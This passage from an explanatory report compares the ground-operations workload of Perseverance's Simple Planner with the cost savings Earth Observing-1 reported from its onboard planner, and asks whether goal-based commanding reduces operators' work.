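Development of Simple Planner began in 2016, and the main test campaign for the flight software began in October 2021. Parjan and Gaines report that, for the first release, engineers tested 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests and resolved 57 anomalies. The engineers resolved some anomalies by changing the software and others by giving operators new rules to follow, which added to the daily work. By early 2025, Reich and Chien counted 182 test cases in 35 groups and 59 problem reports from testing. Heating caused several of the most serious problems.

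The mission then tested the planner with people and hardware, in stages:

| Date | Trial |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Teams planned and ran selected activities on a near-copy of the rover on Earth, including a first drive under the planner |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controlled the rover on Mars three times, first for about 30 minutes with dummy activities and finally for a whole sol of real work |
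| August 2023 | Teams rehearsed the complete process for about two weeks, using the rover on Earth |

Waldram notes that missions rarely attempt a rehearsal like the one in August while they are operating a rover. Staff had to do some of the practice planning on days off from normal planning.

In July 2023, more than 150 people took part in seven live training sessions, with over ten hours of material. If everyone attended every session, the training took at least 1,500 hours of staff time, not counting preparation. Teams also practised with the ground tools in exercises between April and September.

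For about six months, the mission staffed a new role, the onboard planner (OBP) Chair. This specialist explained the planner's behaviour to the rest of the shift, checked the new files and rebuilt the record of what the rover had done. Other engineers later took over these duties, so the mission no longer needed a separate person, but some of the work remained.

Waldram said planning shifts averaged 6.5 hours, against a target of five. Eight days earlier, Hazelrig and colleagues had said that single-sol plans took under six hours on average. Both figures could be right if plans for several sols take longer. Hazelrig and colleagues also said the time had fallen by another hour since the planner came into use.

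The missed target is weak evidence that the planner slowed the team down. The mission set the five-hour goal in 2018 for all its planning, and Hazelrig and colleagues write that even five hours left "negative margin". Curiosity's team needed about seven hours in 2020. Isolating the planner's effect would require the average planning time for Perseverance's shifts just before the change, with plans of similar difficulty, which neither talk gives.

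From October 2023 to March 2025, 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports concerned Simple Planner. Waldram says the team counted problems with anything new in operations. Only six reports involved activities that failed. He attributes about three and a half of these to heating data, one and a half to the flight software and one to a ground process. The ground teams caught far more problems than appeared on the rover, and none of the problems forced the mission to return to master sequences.

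All these figures cover the whole planning system, including flexible timing, automatic heating, waking and sleeping, and new ground tools, so they do not show how much work alternatives add for operators. Most of the training and testing would have been necessary even if every activity had been mandatory. The mission came closest to judging alternatives directly when it left switch groups off because their usefulness did not justify the cost, but it published no estimate of that cost.

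The talks and papers about Perseverance don't give the hours of staff time needed to add an option. They don't compare shifts with many optional activities against shifts with few, or separate the time spent writing an option from the time spent checking it. The weather observations that the rover often repeats probably take little time to add because the team can reuse the commands and estimates. A new option for a single sol could take many times longer.

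### What Earth Observing-1 saved

Earth Observing-1 cost less to operate after the onboard planner came into use. Sherwood and colleagues report the most detailed estimate of the saving, about $1 million a year, in their paper on automating operations.

| Work | Yearly cost without the software | Yearly cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planning and writing command sequences | $800,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
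| Planning observations | $1,140,000 | $720,000 | $420,000 |
| Total | $1,940,000 | $920,000 | $1,020,000 |

The satellite's flight operations team made these estimates by adding up the cost of each function, such as flight dynamics and writing sequences. The baseline was a mission that lacked the autonomy software but could take about 100 observations a week and switch to an urgent target within 24 hours. The team used past spending where it could, and based the cost with the software on experience up to September 2005. From October 2005 to February 2006, the satellite stayed within the lower budget and met or exceeded its science requirements.

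This estimate is much better evidence than a forecast, but it does not simply compare two years' accounts. The baseline included routine changes of target within a day, which had been difficult under the old process. If that ability would have required more staff, the estimate overstates how much the mission's actual spending fell. The figures also exclude the cost of developing and testing the software.

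Other published figures are higher. In *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues cite the mission manager's estimate that labour costs for ground operations fell from $2.5 million to $1 million a year. Space.com's *Autonomous Software Improves Data Flow* reports, citing Chien, that mission costs fell from $3.6 million to $1.6 million. The three estimates probably count different expenses. In all three, costs fell by more than half, but only the $1 million estimate has a defined baseline.

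The paper on operational lessons also claims that the software could save $115.5 million over five years. Of this, $108 million is the value of extra science, calculated by valuing the mission's images at $2.4 million a year and assuming that the software makes the science ten times as valuable. Nobody paid the $108 million, and it did not reduce the operating budget. The remaining $7.5 million, or 6.5 percent of the total, is savings in operations.

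### Why goals can reduce ground work

An observation request could be just a target and a few camera settings, because the software worked out the steps from a model that engineers had built. When a planner can only choose among finished activities, each new activity needs its own commands and estimates.

Whether the model is worth building depends on how often the mission uses it. If the model takes 5,000 hours to build and test and saves half an hour per observation, it takes 10,000 observations to recover those hours. That is almost two years at 100 observations a week, or about 19 years at ten a week. Earth Observing-1 was well suited to goals because it did much the same thing thousands of times. A rover's work varies more from day to day, so its model would need more kinds of activity, and each kind would save less time.

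The Earth Observing-1 record supports only part of this explanation, because the mission automated its ground planning at the same time, with a program called ASPEN. People still set the priorities, but ASPEN selected the targets and scheduled the downlinks and turns. The mission saved $420,000 on planning observations by automating their selection, so much of that saving probably did not depend on sending goals to the spacecraft. The other $600,000 came from both automated scheduling on the ground and sending goals instead of command sequences, and Sherwood and colleagues do not separate the two.

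Some of the saving seems to have come from using goals. Operators could send a week of goals, then small updates as predictions of the orbit improved, instead of uploading detailed commands every day. Goal files went up automatically, which let the mission reduce weekend staffing. But the team still ran the goals on ground testbeds first, and flight dynamics specialists still wrote the commands for changing the orbit.

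Operators need not write much by hand to list alternatives, either. For BIROS, DLR's ground software was to build the alternatives from customers' requests. A similar program could probably produce three sizes of mosaic from one description. The evidence shows that automating repetitive planning saves work, but not that goals always take less work to prepare than a list. Neither the Earth Observing-1 team nor the Perseverance team tried both methods on the same work.

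Goals also require new work on the ground. In the process Castano and colleagues propose, operators express what scientists want as goals and priorities that the planner can use. Software then predicts the range of possible results and suggests changes, and the operators revise the goals and try again. Changing one goal can affect distant parts of the plan, so operators have to recheck work they had already accepted. With a fixed sequence, they can predict the spacecraft's behaviour from a single list of commands, so they have far fewer outcomes to examine.
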